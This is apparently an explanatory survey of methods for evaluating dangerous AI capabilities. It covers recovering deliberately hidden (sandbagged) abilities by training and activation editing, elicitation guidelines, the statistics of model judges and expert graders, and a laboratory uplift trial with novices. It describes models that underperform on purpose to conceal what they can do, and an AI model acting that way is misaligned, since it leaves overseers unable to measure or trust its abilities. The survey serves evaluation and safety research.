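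Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, ran a harder test. One team secretly locked two of five models, and another team had to identify the underperforming ones. Prompting misled the second team, because many prompts raised the scores of ordinary models as much as those of the locked ones. Training on one correct demonstration of the tested task fully restored both locked models, but the team ran out of time to try it on one of them during the game. The team classified only two of the five models correctly.

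Training on a different task was less reliable. It helped a model that underperformed on many tasks, but not one that underperformed only on hacking exercises. Training the models not to refuse helped neither. So an evaluator who suspects a model is underperforming on one dangerous task probably has to train it on that task or on something very close to it.

Researchers can also edit a model's activations, the numbers it computes while reading and writing, without retraining it. In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) recorded models' activations when they performed well and when they held back. They calculated the average difference between the two and, at a few points in the network, reset the activations along that difference to their values during good performance. On eleven password-locked models with up to 32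 billion parameters, this closed 94% to 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores between holding back and performing well, about as much as fine-tuning did. Adding random noise to the weights failed on all eleven models.

The method needs a few examples of the model performing well, but they don't have to involve the dangerous subject. Le and colleagues measured a difference using school science questions, and it also unlocked hidden knowledge of hazardous subjects, as long as they had hidden both kinds of knowledge in the same way. The edits failed against circuit breaking, which hides an ability differently, by disrupting the activations again each time the model computes a token.

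Fine-tuning doesn't always do so well. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports the accuracy of two Mistral models, one raw and one tuned to follow instructions, after several attempts to bring out a hidden ability:

| Method | Password lock, raw model | Password lock, tuned model | Circuit breaking, raw model | Circuit breaking, tuned model |
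|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Fine-tuning a small set of added weights | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |

On the password-locked models, putting five examples in the prompt beat fine-tuning by 19 and 30 percentage points, but fine-tuning did better against circuit breaking. Fine-tuning results on the password-locked models also varied widely, with a reported spread of about ±12 and ±11 points over five training runs. Evaluators therefore need to repeat training runs as they would any other attempt at elicitation.

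These figures are hard to reconcile with the near-complete recovery in the other studies. Differences in training data and settings may explain the gap, but an evaluator of a real model doesn't know which settings are right. The safest approach is probably to try several methods, choose the one with the highest score, and confirm that score on fresh tasks.

### Why fine-tuning may still set the limit too low

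Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning might set the upper bound on a model's ability too low. Humans may not be able to demonstrate the model's best approach, because its strengths differ from theirs. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like people might make them worse. Expert demonstrations are also expensive, and a few may not be enough for a hard skill.

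Training may also fail to remove underperformance on a single task. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains the model on a random five and tests it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test set, where the model gets no direct training on it. If the training set instead contains thousands of tasks, underperformance on one of them barely changes the average error that training reduces, so training may leave it in place.

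If a model never tries an approach that works during reinforcement learning, p is zero, and so is the chance that a group contains a success, 1 − (1 − p)^G, however large the group. Redwood suggests that people propose the approach, check that the model follows it competently, and write a substitute if the result looks suspiciously poor. This works only for approaches that people can think of.

Some abilities may not come directly from training. For example, a future model might be able to learn on the job for a month even though its developers trained it only on tasks that last days. The developers might then have no practical way to train it to show that ability.

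Experiments with hidden abilities can't settle these doubts, because researchers can only measure the recovery of abilities they already know how to bring out. Redwood still thinks that a few varied experiments of this kind would do much to reduce them. It expects that if training penalises a simple habit such as deliberate underperformance, the habit will disappear after few examples, as refusals do.

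### When training teaches a new skill

Training can also raise a score beyond what the model could achieve before. In the auditing game, one demonstration raised a locked model's score on hacking exercises by about 35 percentage points, while unlocking it with the password raised the score by only 13. A model with nothing hidden gained 10 points on difficult science questions. The clearest case was noughts and crosses against a program that always played the same way. After one demonstration, most models won or drew nearly every game, which they could do by repeating the moves they had seen. Taylor and colleagues also kept whichever stage of training scored best on the test itself, which favours lucky results.

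How much it matters whether training reveals a skill or adds one depends on who could use the model. If the weights are public, a skill that an attacker can add with one demonstration is about as dangerous as one the model already had. If adding the skill takes a million expert examples, few attackers could do it, and a test that included such training would overstate the risk. A customer who can only send prompts can't add the skill by training in either case.

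Accuracy before and after training doesn't separate the two cases. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much information the model absorbs along the way. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its loss, which is −log₂ of the probability it gives the correct answer. They subtract the finished model's average loss on new examples and add up the differences:

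excess description length = sum over examples of (loss before training on the example − final loss on new examples)

Suppose two models both start with a loss of 2 bits per example and finish at 0.2 bits after 100 examples. One drops to 0.2 after five examples, so its total loss above 0.2 is 5 × 1.8, or 9 bits. The other improves steadily to the end, for a total of about 90 bits. The first model probably had the skill already and needed only to learn what the task required, while the second had to learn much more.

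Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, because learning the required answer format also takes information and would add to the total. They also explain that training on random answers gives a total near zero because there is nothing to learn, so a low total points to an existing skill only if the model also improved. The total also changes with the training method, so evaluators need to use the same method when they compare models.

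Another approach is to restrict the training so tightly that it can't teach the model much. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, adjusting 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two sentences of text, so most of the recovered skill must have been in the model already.

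Evaluators can also give the same training to a weaker model that they know has no hidden ability. If the weaker model improves as much as the model being tested, the improvement is poor evidence of a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues' weaker model gained 10 points on a set of reasoning tasks, which made them less confident that other models that gained had been underperforming.

### Deciding that the effort was enough

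METR, which began as ARC Evals, published elicitation guidelines in 2024. It called them reasoned guesses and had not yet run a full evaluation with them. Evaluators first train the model in following instructions and using tools. They then study its failures on a set of development tasks, keeping the test tasks separate, and sort the failures into three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are refusals and a bug that cuts off the instructions. Evaluators fix these even during the final test, or count the run as a success.
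- Real failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical idea, have no obvious fix. Evaluators try to remove them on the development tasks and accept any that remain in the final test.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on another. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens. Evaluators can fix these during the final test, or work on them beforehand and accept what remains.

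If 30 of 100 failed runs ended in refusals, an evaluator following these rules couldn't report 100 failures. They would have to either count those 30 as successes or fix the problem and then continue or rerun them.

Evaluators may stop once they have dealt with every spurious failure and addressed all the major kinds of failure, or the five most important if new kinds keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model dramatically and don't expect another team to do much better. They don't have to rule out that a team trying 100 strategies would find a large gain within a week. This standard is realistic for an evaluator but weak if the likely attackers include such a team. METR suggests checking the declaration later by asking another team to try to improve the model.

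The guidelines also cover the risk of overstating a model's ability. Long verbatim quotations from a known solution suggest that the model memorised the task. A much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks suggests that the evaluators' improvements work only on the development tasks.

METR also proposes running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to check that the lock doesn't lower the final score. This would be a positive control for the elicitation. METR made the check optional, but the conflicting fine-tuning results since then are a good reason to require it.

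UK AISI's protocol for elicitation experiments is a checklist. Researchers establish a baseline, run a pilot study, fix egregious failures, make sure the model uses its tools properly, and exhaust the prompting techniques that might help. They report both successful and failed techniques so that colleagues don't repeat the failures. Under this protocol, researchers have done enough when they have worked through the techniques they know. UK AISI's summary sets no minimum number of attempts or hours. UK AISI also uses these experiments to judge what attackers with different levels of skill, specialist knowledge and computing power could achieve.

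A team that tunes its methods on the same tasks it reports results on tends to overstate the model's ability. *Best Practice* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) refers evaluators to UK AISI's protocol, which splits the tasks three ways. Evaluators explore with two to five tasks, tune on about 70% to 80% of the total, and keep 20% to 30% unseen until the final test.

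The split leaves only four to six of 20 tasks for the final test, which makes it harder to rule out a capability. If the model fails all of six randomly chosen tasks, the 95% upper limit on the share of such tasks it can do is 39%, compared with 14% if it fails all 20. The network describes its percentages as a rule of thumb. Evaluators with few tasks probably need to write more before they start tuning.

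## Grading attempts that no program can check

A program that checks answers can grade a million attempts almost as easily as ten. For a laboratory plan or a persuasive message, a person or a second language model has to judge each answer, and either can overlook a success. Evaluators who overlook a success record a false negative, though a person misusing the model may also gain little from a success they fail to notice.

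### Finding one good attempt in a thousand

Suppose a model attempts to plan a laboratory procedure 1,000 times, and one of the plans would work. Experts don't have time to read them all, so the evaluators first use a model judge, a language model that passes or rejects each plan. It passes 90% of good plans (its catch rate) and 2% of bad ones (its false-pass rate).

The judge has a 90% chance of passing the one working plan, and on average it also passes about 20 of the 999 bad ones (999 × 0.02). The experts therefore read about 21 plans instead of 1,000.

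The experts can't skip this reading and rely on the number of passes. If all 1,000 plans were bad, the judge would still pass about 20, and chance alone would typically move that number by four or five. A standard correction, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains, estimates the true share of good answers from the share that the judge passes:

estimated share of good answers = (share passed − false-pass rate) / (catch rate − false-pass rate)

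This method works well when successes are common. If the judge passes 300 of the 1,000 plans, the estimated success rate is 32%. When successes are rare, a difference of a few passes can change the estimate severalfold. With 21 passes the estimate is 0.1%, with 25 it is 0.6%, and with 16 it is −0.5%, which is impossible.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends measuring them on human-labelled answers and including their uncertainty in the final confidence interval. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) did this for a judge similar to the one in the example. GPT-5.4 had to decide whether comments from two reviewers were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and rejected 91 of 94 others. Three false passes in 94 are consistent with a false-pass rate of about 1% to 9%, so such a judge might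 pass between 7 and 90 of 1,000 bad plans.

### How missed successes weaken the conclusion

Suppose the experts read every plan that the judge passed and find none that would work. As with reviewers who miss flaws in transcripts, the evaluators have to divide the rule-of-three limit by the catch rate, s, which gives 3/(s × n). After 1,000 attempts, a catch rate of 90% raises the 95% upper limit on the success rate p from 0.3% to 0.33%. Experts miss successes too. If they recognise 80% of the good plans they read, the combined catch rate is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the limit rises to 0.42%. To conclude that a user who tries 100 times has less than a 10% chance of success, the evaluators would then need about 3,950 failures instead of 2,844.

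False passes don't affect this limit as long as the experts reject them; they only take up reading time. Evaluators looking for a rare success should therefore prefer a lenient judge to a strict one, as long as the experts have time to read every attempt it passes.

To measure the catch rate, evaluators can mix known good answers in with the model's attempts. If the judge passes all of 10 planted answers, its catch rate is at least 74% with 95% confidence. If it passes all of 30, the rate is at least 90%. Reading a sample of the rejected answers is much less informative. If experts read 100 of the 979 rejected plans and found nothing good, up to 3% of the rejected plans, or 29, could still work.

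People usually write planted answers using methods they know, so a judge that accepts those answers may still reject an unfamiliar method that works. If the judge rejects every working plan that uses an unfamiliar method, s is zero for those plans, and no number of attempts can set an upper limit on how often the model produces them.

Results from a judge that never passes anything are especially hard to interpret. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automatic checks on a company's food-ordering assistant. These checks looked for defects instead of successes, but the statistics are the same. The final check flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. With no flags, the correction formula can't recover the true defect rate.

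Part of the cause was how the company had set up the grading. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote notes about suspected bugs in 125, but its scoring sheet had categories only for understanding the request, tone and personalisation. It filed 113 of the 114 notes about orders and confirmations under tone. Those scores had no effect on the final check anyway, because it used only crashes and a few fixed rules. Planting a few known defects would have exposed the problem quickly.

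### Having a good answer and choosing it

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, measure how much a user loses by having to choose among a model's answers. Their generation-verification gap is pass@k minus the share of tasks on which a selection method picks a correct answer.

The simplest method is majority voting, which chooses the most common answer. It tends to miss rare successes because the correct answer must get more votes than any wrong one. *From Discovery to Decision* (Li and Li, 2026) gives the example of a model that answers correctly 30% of the time, gives no usable answer 10% of the time, and answers incorrectly the other 60%. Sixteen attempts almost always include a correct answer. But the correct answer wins the vote only 7.4% of the time if the model always makes the same mistake, compared with 88.7%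 if its mistakes are spread evenly over 32 different wrong answers.

More attempts can therefore widen the gap between the share of problems a model solves at least once and the share it gets right by voting. In Li and Li's reanalysis of the attempts that Brown and colleagues recorded on the MATH problems, the share that the larger Llama model solved at least once rose from 80.0% to 95.2% as attempts increased from 16 to 1,024, while voting accuracy stayed near 60%. Making a model's mistakes less uniform can improve voting. On a word-sorting task, shuffling the input between attempts raised one small model's voting accuracy by 21 percentage points, although its accuracy on individual attempts stayed about the same.

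Voting is even less suited to laboratory plans, because two working plans will rarely match. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) tested 498 causal reasoning problems that can have several valid answers. The model produced at least one valid answer for 23.1% of them, but voting chose a valid answer for only 8.2%. A judge model with 72 billion parameters chose one for 8.6%, which is too close to voting to count as an improvement.

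Other methods do better by scoring each answer. Saad-Falcon and colleagues combined 33 model judges and reward models, which are models trained to score answers. Their system, Weaver, turns each score into a yes-or-no vote and discards the least useful scorers. It then estimates the accuracy of the rest, mostly from how often their votes agree, and gives the more accurate ones more weight. *GRACE* (2026) instead used a selector to choose among several answers to questions about tables of data. When the answers included a correct one, the selector chose it 86.3% of the time.

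| Experiment | One attempt or a random pick | Majority vote | Judge or scorer | At least one correct answer | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saad-Falcon and colleagues, four tests, 100 attempts | 68.4% | 72.2% | 87.7% | 91.9% | 82% |
| *GRACE*, questions about data | 62.9% | 63.1% | 66.9% | 77.6% | 27% |
| *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails*, 72B judge | 7.2% | 8.2% | 8.6% | 23.1% | 9% |

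The last column compares the improvement over one attempt with the improvement from always choosing a correct attempt when there is one. Weaver's strong result comes from tests on which the model was usually right the first time. On a harder mathematics test, where few attempts were correct, Weaver had trouble choosing a correct one. The best single reward model reached only 72.7% on the four main tests, so much of the gain came from combining many scorers well.

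A judge can help most when the correct answer is in the minority. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging* (2026), the judge's top-ranked answer from a pool of eight was right 69% of the time, about five percentage points more than voting. On questions where correct answers were present but less common, the judge beat voting 54.5% of the time and did worse 24.5% of the time. On questions where most answers were correct, voting was more often the better method. None of these experiments required a judge to find one good answer among a thousand, which is probably much harder.

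A judge can also agree fairly well with people overall and still choose badly. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, studied a judge whose scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels. When it chose among four answers to the same prompt, it achieved only 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Much of that correlation came from differences between prompts, and among answers to a single prompt it was only 0.27. The judge also gave tied scores in 67% of comparisons. Asking the judge to compare two answers directly raised that 21% to 61%. Evaluators therefore need to measure a judge's errors on several answers to the same dangerous task, not across a mixture of tasks.

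### The limits of trying again

A user with an imperfect judge might keep generating answers until one passes. If f is the false-pass rate, the chance that a passed answer is good is

s × p / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

This formula doesn't depend on the number of attempts. In the laboratory example, a plan that passes has a 4.3% chance of working, whether the user stops after 50 attempts or a million. Pass@k would approach 100% as attempts increase.

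Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this argument and tested it with the programming models of the time. They let each model try repeatedly until its code passed a standard set of tests, then checked that code with much more thorough tests. Weaker models more often wrote code that passed the standard tests but was wrong. Some did this so often that even with unlimited attempts they couldn't match the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

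They also calculated the best number of attempts when wrong answers are penalized. A correct program earned one point, a wrong program that passed the standard tests lost a set number of points, and finding nothing scored zero. If a wrong program lost four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves carried no penalty. With a high enough penalty for wrong programs, the best limit was zero. Models solved the easy problems within a few attempts, so later passes came mostly from hard problems, where a pass was more likely to be false.

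The best number of attempts was much higher for some models, especially when the penalty for a wrong answer was small, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain why. Their experiments covered only programming, and their verifiers never rejected correct code. The formula's limit applies to any task, but only if the user has to act on the first answer that passes and can't try another after seeing it fail.

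### How the cost of checking limits useful attempts

The number of useful attempts therefore depends on how many answers the user can test. Suppose somebody has the time and materials for three laboratory tests. Without a judge, 1,000 plans would help them no more than three, because they would be picking at random. The table shows what changes if they have a judge with a 90% catch rate and generate plans until three pass. As before, one plan in 1,000 works.

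| Judge's false-pass rate | Plans passed out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed plan works | Chance that at least one of three tests succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 101 | 0.9% | 2.7% |
| 2% | 21 | 4.3% | 12% |
| 0.5% | 6 | 15% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 47% | 85% |

With a 2% false-pass rate, trying a plan that passed the check makes sense only if the gain from a success is at least 22 times the loss from a failure, which may include weeks of work and some risk of getting caught. This is the best argument for ignoring very rare successes on tasks that are hard to check. Even organisations with plenty of experts struggle to check what models produce. According to *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026), OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from about 4,000 attempted problems, and about half were unverified at release.

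One reply is that some users can see from real-world results which attempts worked. A person who sends a thousand persuasive messages can see who responds, so all thousand attempts may be useful even though the evaluators had no verifier. McFadyen and colleagues found that feedback during an attempt can also help, on tests where the model learned whether its answers were right. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, argues that the gap between producing and verifying an idea nearly disappears where an exact check is easy to run, and that verification becomes the limiting step elsewhere. In a laboratory project, some steps may show quickly whether they worked, while others may take months to do so.

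Expert users can also do some of the checking by reading. Suppose an expert recognises 90% of the good plans, wrongly accepts 10% of the bad ones, and makes different mistakes from the judge. After reading the 21 plans that the judge passed, the expert would keep about three, each with a 29% chance of working. At least one of three laboratory tests would then succeed about 64% of the time, compared with 12% for a user who relied on the judge alone. However, such an expert may need less help from the model. Uplift trials are a better way to measure how well real users choose.

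Judges are also improving. Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, built a system called OSVerify to check mathematical proofs without an answer key. It works in three steps:

1. A model splits the proof into smaller and smaller parts and lists possible errors in each part and in the whole.
2. A second model, the validator, examines each suspected error several times and decides whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof.
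3. The system rejects the proof if the validator confirms any such error often enough.

Nie and colleagues compared this method with asking a judge about the whole proof 16 times. They set both methods to reject no more than 5% of valid proofs.

| Method, using the model gpt-oss-120b | Invalid competition proofs passed | Invalid research-level proofs passed |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated judging of the whole proof | 62% | 64% |
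| OSVerify | 30% | 42% |
| OSVerify with a trained validator | 10% | 38% |

Running the ordinary judge more times soon stopped helping, because repetition reduces random variation in its verdicts but doesn't correct its consistent errors. The researchers deliberately chose fairly weak models to simulate problems beyond a judge's ability. They also used the test proofs to set the rejection thresholds, so the results are probably a little optimistic.

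Even the best of these false-pass rates is well above the 2% in the laboratory example. When successes are rare, a judge multiplies the value of each real test by about s/f. That ratio is 45 in the laboratory example, about nine for the trained system on competition proofs and only 2.5 on research-level proofs. With stronger models, though, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI mathematics preprints that the researchers examined, and human experts confirmed the mistakes. The preprints' main conclusions held after revision.

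An evaluator who assumes that a laboratory user can make only three useful attempts may therefore be assuming that the user has no judge. With the judge from the example, three laboratory tests are equivalent to about 130 attempts. The evaluator would then need to see about 3,700 failures to conclude that the user's chance of success is below 10%, compared with 86 for three attempts. The evaluator also has to raise the estimate of useful attempts whenever a better judge becomes available, even if the tested model hasn't changed.

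### Rubrics and expert graders

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must contain. Experts write it once for each task, and a model judge can then apply it to thousands of attempts at little cost. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes this approach for long questions about biological threats. OpenAI wrote the rubrics with Gryphon Scientific, which has experience with dangerous biological agents, and used its o1-preview model as the judge. OpenAI compared the judge's grades with those of a biosecurity expert and revised both the rubrics and the judge. But checking against a single expert can't show where experts disagree.

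Good rubrics take a lot of work. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,466 questions about what people infer from images and videos, each with a reference answer and a rubric. Only 522 (15%) passed three rounds of review. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion, which works well here because most questions have only one criterion.

Requiring a long laboratory plan to meet every criterion could hide successes. If a judge correctly recognises each satisfied criterion 98% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it passes a good answer 90% of the time when there are five criteria but only 67% of the time when there are 20. Evaluators can catch some of the good plans that the judge fails by sending experts any plan judged to meet nearly all the criteria. A rubric may also penalise a working method that its writers didn't think of, which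 matters most when the model is inventive.

Experts can recognise an unexpected method, but they make mistakes too. Nie and colleagues describe a draft proof in which OSVerify found a mistake that human reviewers and 12 rounds of AI review had missed. Experts can also report problems that aren't real. In one batch of Zhang and colleagues' conversations, reviewers suspected 147 problems, but only 85 remained after other reviewers tried to refute them.

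Blind grading, in which experts don't know where an answer came from or how the judge scored it, removes some sources of bias. The judges of mathematical reasoning described earlier were much less likely to approve the reasoning if the final answer was wrong, and an expert who knows that a judge rejected a plan could be swayed in the same way. Blinding also lets evaluators plant known-good answers to measure how many the experts miss. Blinding adds little work per answer, but every planted answer takes expert time away from real attempts.

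Graders also need to agree on what counts as success. *Agent Solves Stubborn Math Problems* reports on Aletheia, a Google system that proposed solutions to 212 of 700 open mathematical problems. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of these solutions and found 63 technically correct under some reading of the problem, but only 13 correct under the intended one. An evaluator of a dangerous capability who defined success only after seeing the answers could report either number.

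### When agreement between graders is reassuring

Guo and colleagues used models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as judges to grade answers from five models. Each pair of judges agreed on more than 95% of the answers. One judge was stricter by 2.4 percentage points on average, but the ranking of the five models stayed the same, and the Anthropic judge didn't favour its own answers.

High agreement can be misleading when successes are rare. If two judges each pass a random 2% of answers, they agree 96% of the time, because both reject nearly everything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far agreement exceeds chance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The random judges have a kappa of 0, while Guo and colleagues' judges reached at least 0.92.

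Judges can have a high kappa and still be wrong. Guo and colleagues' judges all read the same reference answer and rubric, so a mistake in either could mislead all three. For a dangerous task, evaluators need to check agreement on a set that includes a reasonable number of good answers, and compare the judges with experts as well as with one another. If the judges do well, experts can leave most of the routine grading to them, and evaluators can allow many more attempts. Evaluators have to allow fewer attempts if the judges disagree, because experts then have to read more of the answers.

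### Testing the parts that a program can check

Evaluators can sometimes replace a task that is hard to check with parts that are easier to check. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on three kinds of biological work done on a computer: writing code for laboratory robots, designing DNA fragments for assembly, and evading companies' screening for dangerous DNA orders. Every agent outperformed the median human expert on all three.

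Another approach is to ask questions whose answers are already known. For OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), experts introduced an error into a laboratory procedure and described what would result. The model had to work out what had gone wrong. Because the experts knew the error, grading a short answer was much easier than judging a new plan. Twelve experts with PhDs answered a set of 52 such questions for comparison, and OpenAI set its warning threshold at the 80th-percentile expert's score.

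Mathematicians can choose problems whose solutions are hard to produce but easy to check. *Measuring Progress in Reasoning Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification* (2026) collected 113 such problems to avoid the bottleneck of human review.

When a program can check the attempts, evaluators can run as many as their computing budget allows, but the conclusion is narrower. A model may design DNA fragments well and still be unable to plan a whole project. As with milestones, a model that always fails at the design step may find a way around it. Its failures show that it lacks the larger capability only if every route to that capability requires the step and the user couldn't get it done some other way.

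### Screening with a judge before expert review

If no useful part has a verifier, a judge can screen the attempts and leave the difficult decisions to experts. Nie and colleagues give a formula for the average number of answers experts must read for each good one that reaches them:

1 + (1 − p) × f / (p × s)

In the laboratory example this is about 23. If only one plan in 10,000 worked, it would be about 223, so rarer successes take proportionally more reading even with the same judge. In a real case, Aletheia's own verifier narrowed 700 problems to 212 proposed solutions, and mathematicians still had to examine about 16 of them for each one that was correct as intended.

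The table below shows what can be concluded from 100 expert readings if the experts find no successes. It assumes that each expert recognises 80% of good answers and that two experts miss them independently, so at least one of the two recognises 96%.

| Method | Attempts that 100 readings cover | 95% upper limit on p |
|---|---|---|
| One expert reads each answer | 100 | 3.7% |
| Two experts read each answer | 50 | 6.1% |
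| Judge with a 38% false-pass rate and 95% catch rate, then one expert | about 265 | 1.5% |
| Judge with a 2% false-pass rate and 90% catch rate, then one expert | about 5,000 | 0.08% |

Having a second expert grade every answer makes the limit worse, because it halves the number of attempts and only modestly improves the catch rate. A second expert is more useful if they only confirm apparent successes and check a sample of the rejections.

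The last two rows depend on knowing the judge's catch rate, and measuring it uses some of the same 100 readings. If 30 of them go to planted answers, the better judge covers about 3,500 attempts instead of 5,000, and the limit rises from 0.08% to 0.12%. That loss is small compared with the value of finding out whether the judge would have detected a success.

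## Trials that measure people working with a model

A grader can decide whether a model produced a workable plan, but not whether a novice would have chosen that plan over the bad ones and carried it out. When the concern is how much a model helps people, evaluators can measure that help directly in an uplift trial. Each participant then counts as one observation, even if they send a thousand prompts, because all those prompts depend on the same person's skill and choices.

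### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people like the users they are worried about and assign them at random to two groups. One group works with a model, and the other does the same task without one, usually with ordinary internet access. A laboratory instrument then measures the results, or assessors grade them without knowing which group they came from. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the groups differ much in talent or experience, so a large difference in results is probably due to the model.

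The comparison group matters because people may manage more without a model than evaluators expect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that four people with access to models completed a demanding series of laboratory tasks, as did five people in the comparison group. An evaluator who had tested only the people with access might have credited the models with all four successes.

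### 153 novices in a laboratory

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Most of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of experience with the main techniques. Seventy-seven could use the internet and the newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. The other 76 could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked.

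The tasks used harmless materials to represent the main steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Participants received objectives but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Couriers collected the samples under anonymous codes and mixed the two groups' samples before staff measured them. The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues registered in advance, was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus.

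| Task | Completed with internet only | Completed with models | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24–2.62) |
| Growing cells | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97–1.62) |
| Assembling DNA | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42–1.69) |
| Producing a virus | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72–3.29) |
| Measuring small volumes accurately | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89–1.25) |
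| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57–4.43) |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest, and it was significant among the 128 people who attended nearly every session (79.7% against 62.5%). But the researchers tested several tasks without correcting for the number of tests, so one significant result could easily be due to chance.

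Two later analyses give weak evidence of a modest benefit. A statistical model that pooled all five tasks estimated that access to models multiplies success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers also split four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the model group had a higher success rate on 21 of them. This is weaker evidence than 22 independent comparisons would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so the comparisons largely involve the same people.

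### What the null result can exclude

The trial rules out the large effect that its planners expected. They had assumed that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without a model and 40.4% with one. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 12% without a model and 27% with one. Four of the 77 people in the model group completed the tasks, which puts the upper end of the 95% interval at about 13%, well below both the 40.4% and the 27% predicted for that group.

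The trial can't rule out a doubling, because the interval for the ratio runs up to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

In absolute terms, the interval runs from about ten fewer completions per hundred people to seven more. An increase of seven per hundred might not matter to someone worried about a single novice, but it would mean 70 more completions among 1,000 people who tried. Those completions would still fall well short of a weapon, because participants did each task separately in a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials or combine the steps into one project.

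The result also applies only to these novices and how they used the models. Over the eight weeks, their use ranged from almost no tokens to 1.4 million, and 40% never uploaded an image. Heavier users didn't clearly do better at growing cells, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a benefit from extra use.

### How many participants a smaller effect would need

If a share p₀ of people succeed without a model and p₁ succeed with one, the number needed in each group is roughly

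8.6 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The factor of 8.6 gives a 90% chance of detecting the effect and a 5% risk of a false alarm in a one-sided test, as Hong and colleagues planned. For the rates they assumed, the formula gives 72 people per group, close to their figure of 75. The table instead uses the 6.6% completion rate they observed without models.

| Completion rate with a model | Increase over 6.6% | People needed in each group |
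|---|---|---|
| 19.7% | Threefold | about 110 |
| 13.2% | Twofold | about 350 |
| 9.9% | 1.5-fold | about 1,200 |

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends a 95% chance of detection, which would raise the number of people needed to detect the twofold increase to about 440 per group. Studying rare successes takes more people, just as it takes more attempts in automated tests. Detecting an increase from 20% to 40% takes about 86 people per group, but detecting one from 1% to 2% takes about 2,500.

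A trial can show that a model has no worrying effect only if the whole confidence interval lies below the smallest effect that would cause concern. Failing to detect an effect is not enough. Even if the model had no effect, a trial would need roughly 500 people per group for a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling. The 153 participants in the actual trial spent about 22,600 hours in the laboratory, so 1,000 would spend almost 150,000.

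### Where attempts come in

The participants with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, or roughly 850 each over the trial. Even an answer a model rarely gives could turn up over that many prompts, but the participant would still have to recognise it and carry it out by hand.

Suppose a novice asks a model so many questions that the replies always include a workable procedure, which makes pass@k 100%. If the novice picks that procedure half the time and then carries it out correctly 20% of the time, each laboratory attempt has a 10% chance of success, and three attempts give a 27% chance of at least one success. Better judgement, better technique or more time in the laboratory would raise that chance, but more prompts would not.

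Participants made few laboratory attempts, even though the rules allowed any number. People who succeeded at growing cells typically needed three attempts with models and four without. For assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA, the typical number was two in both groups. Participants also learned as they worked. Those with models succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner on average than those without.

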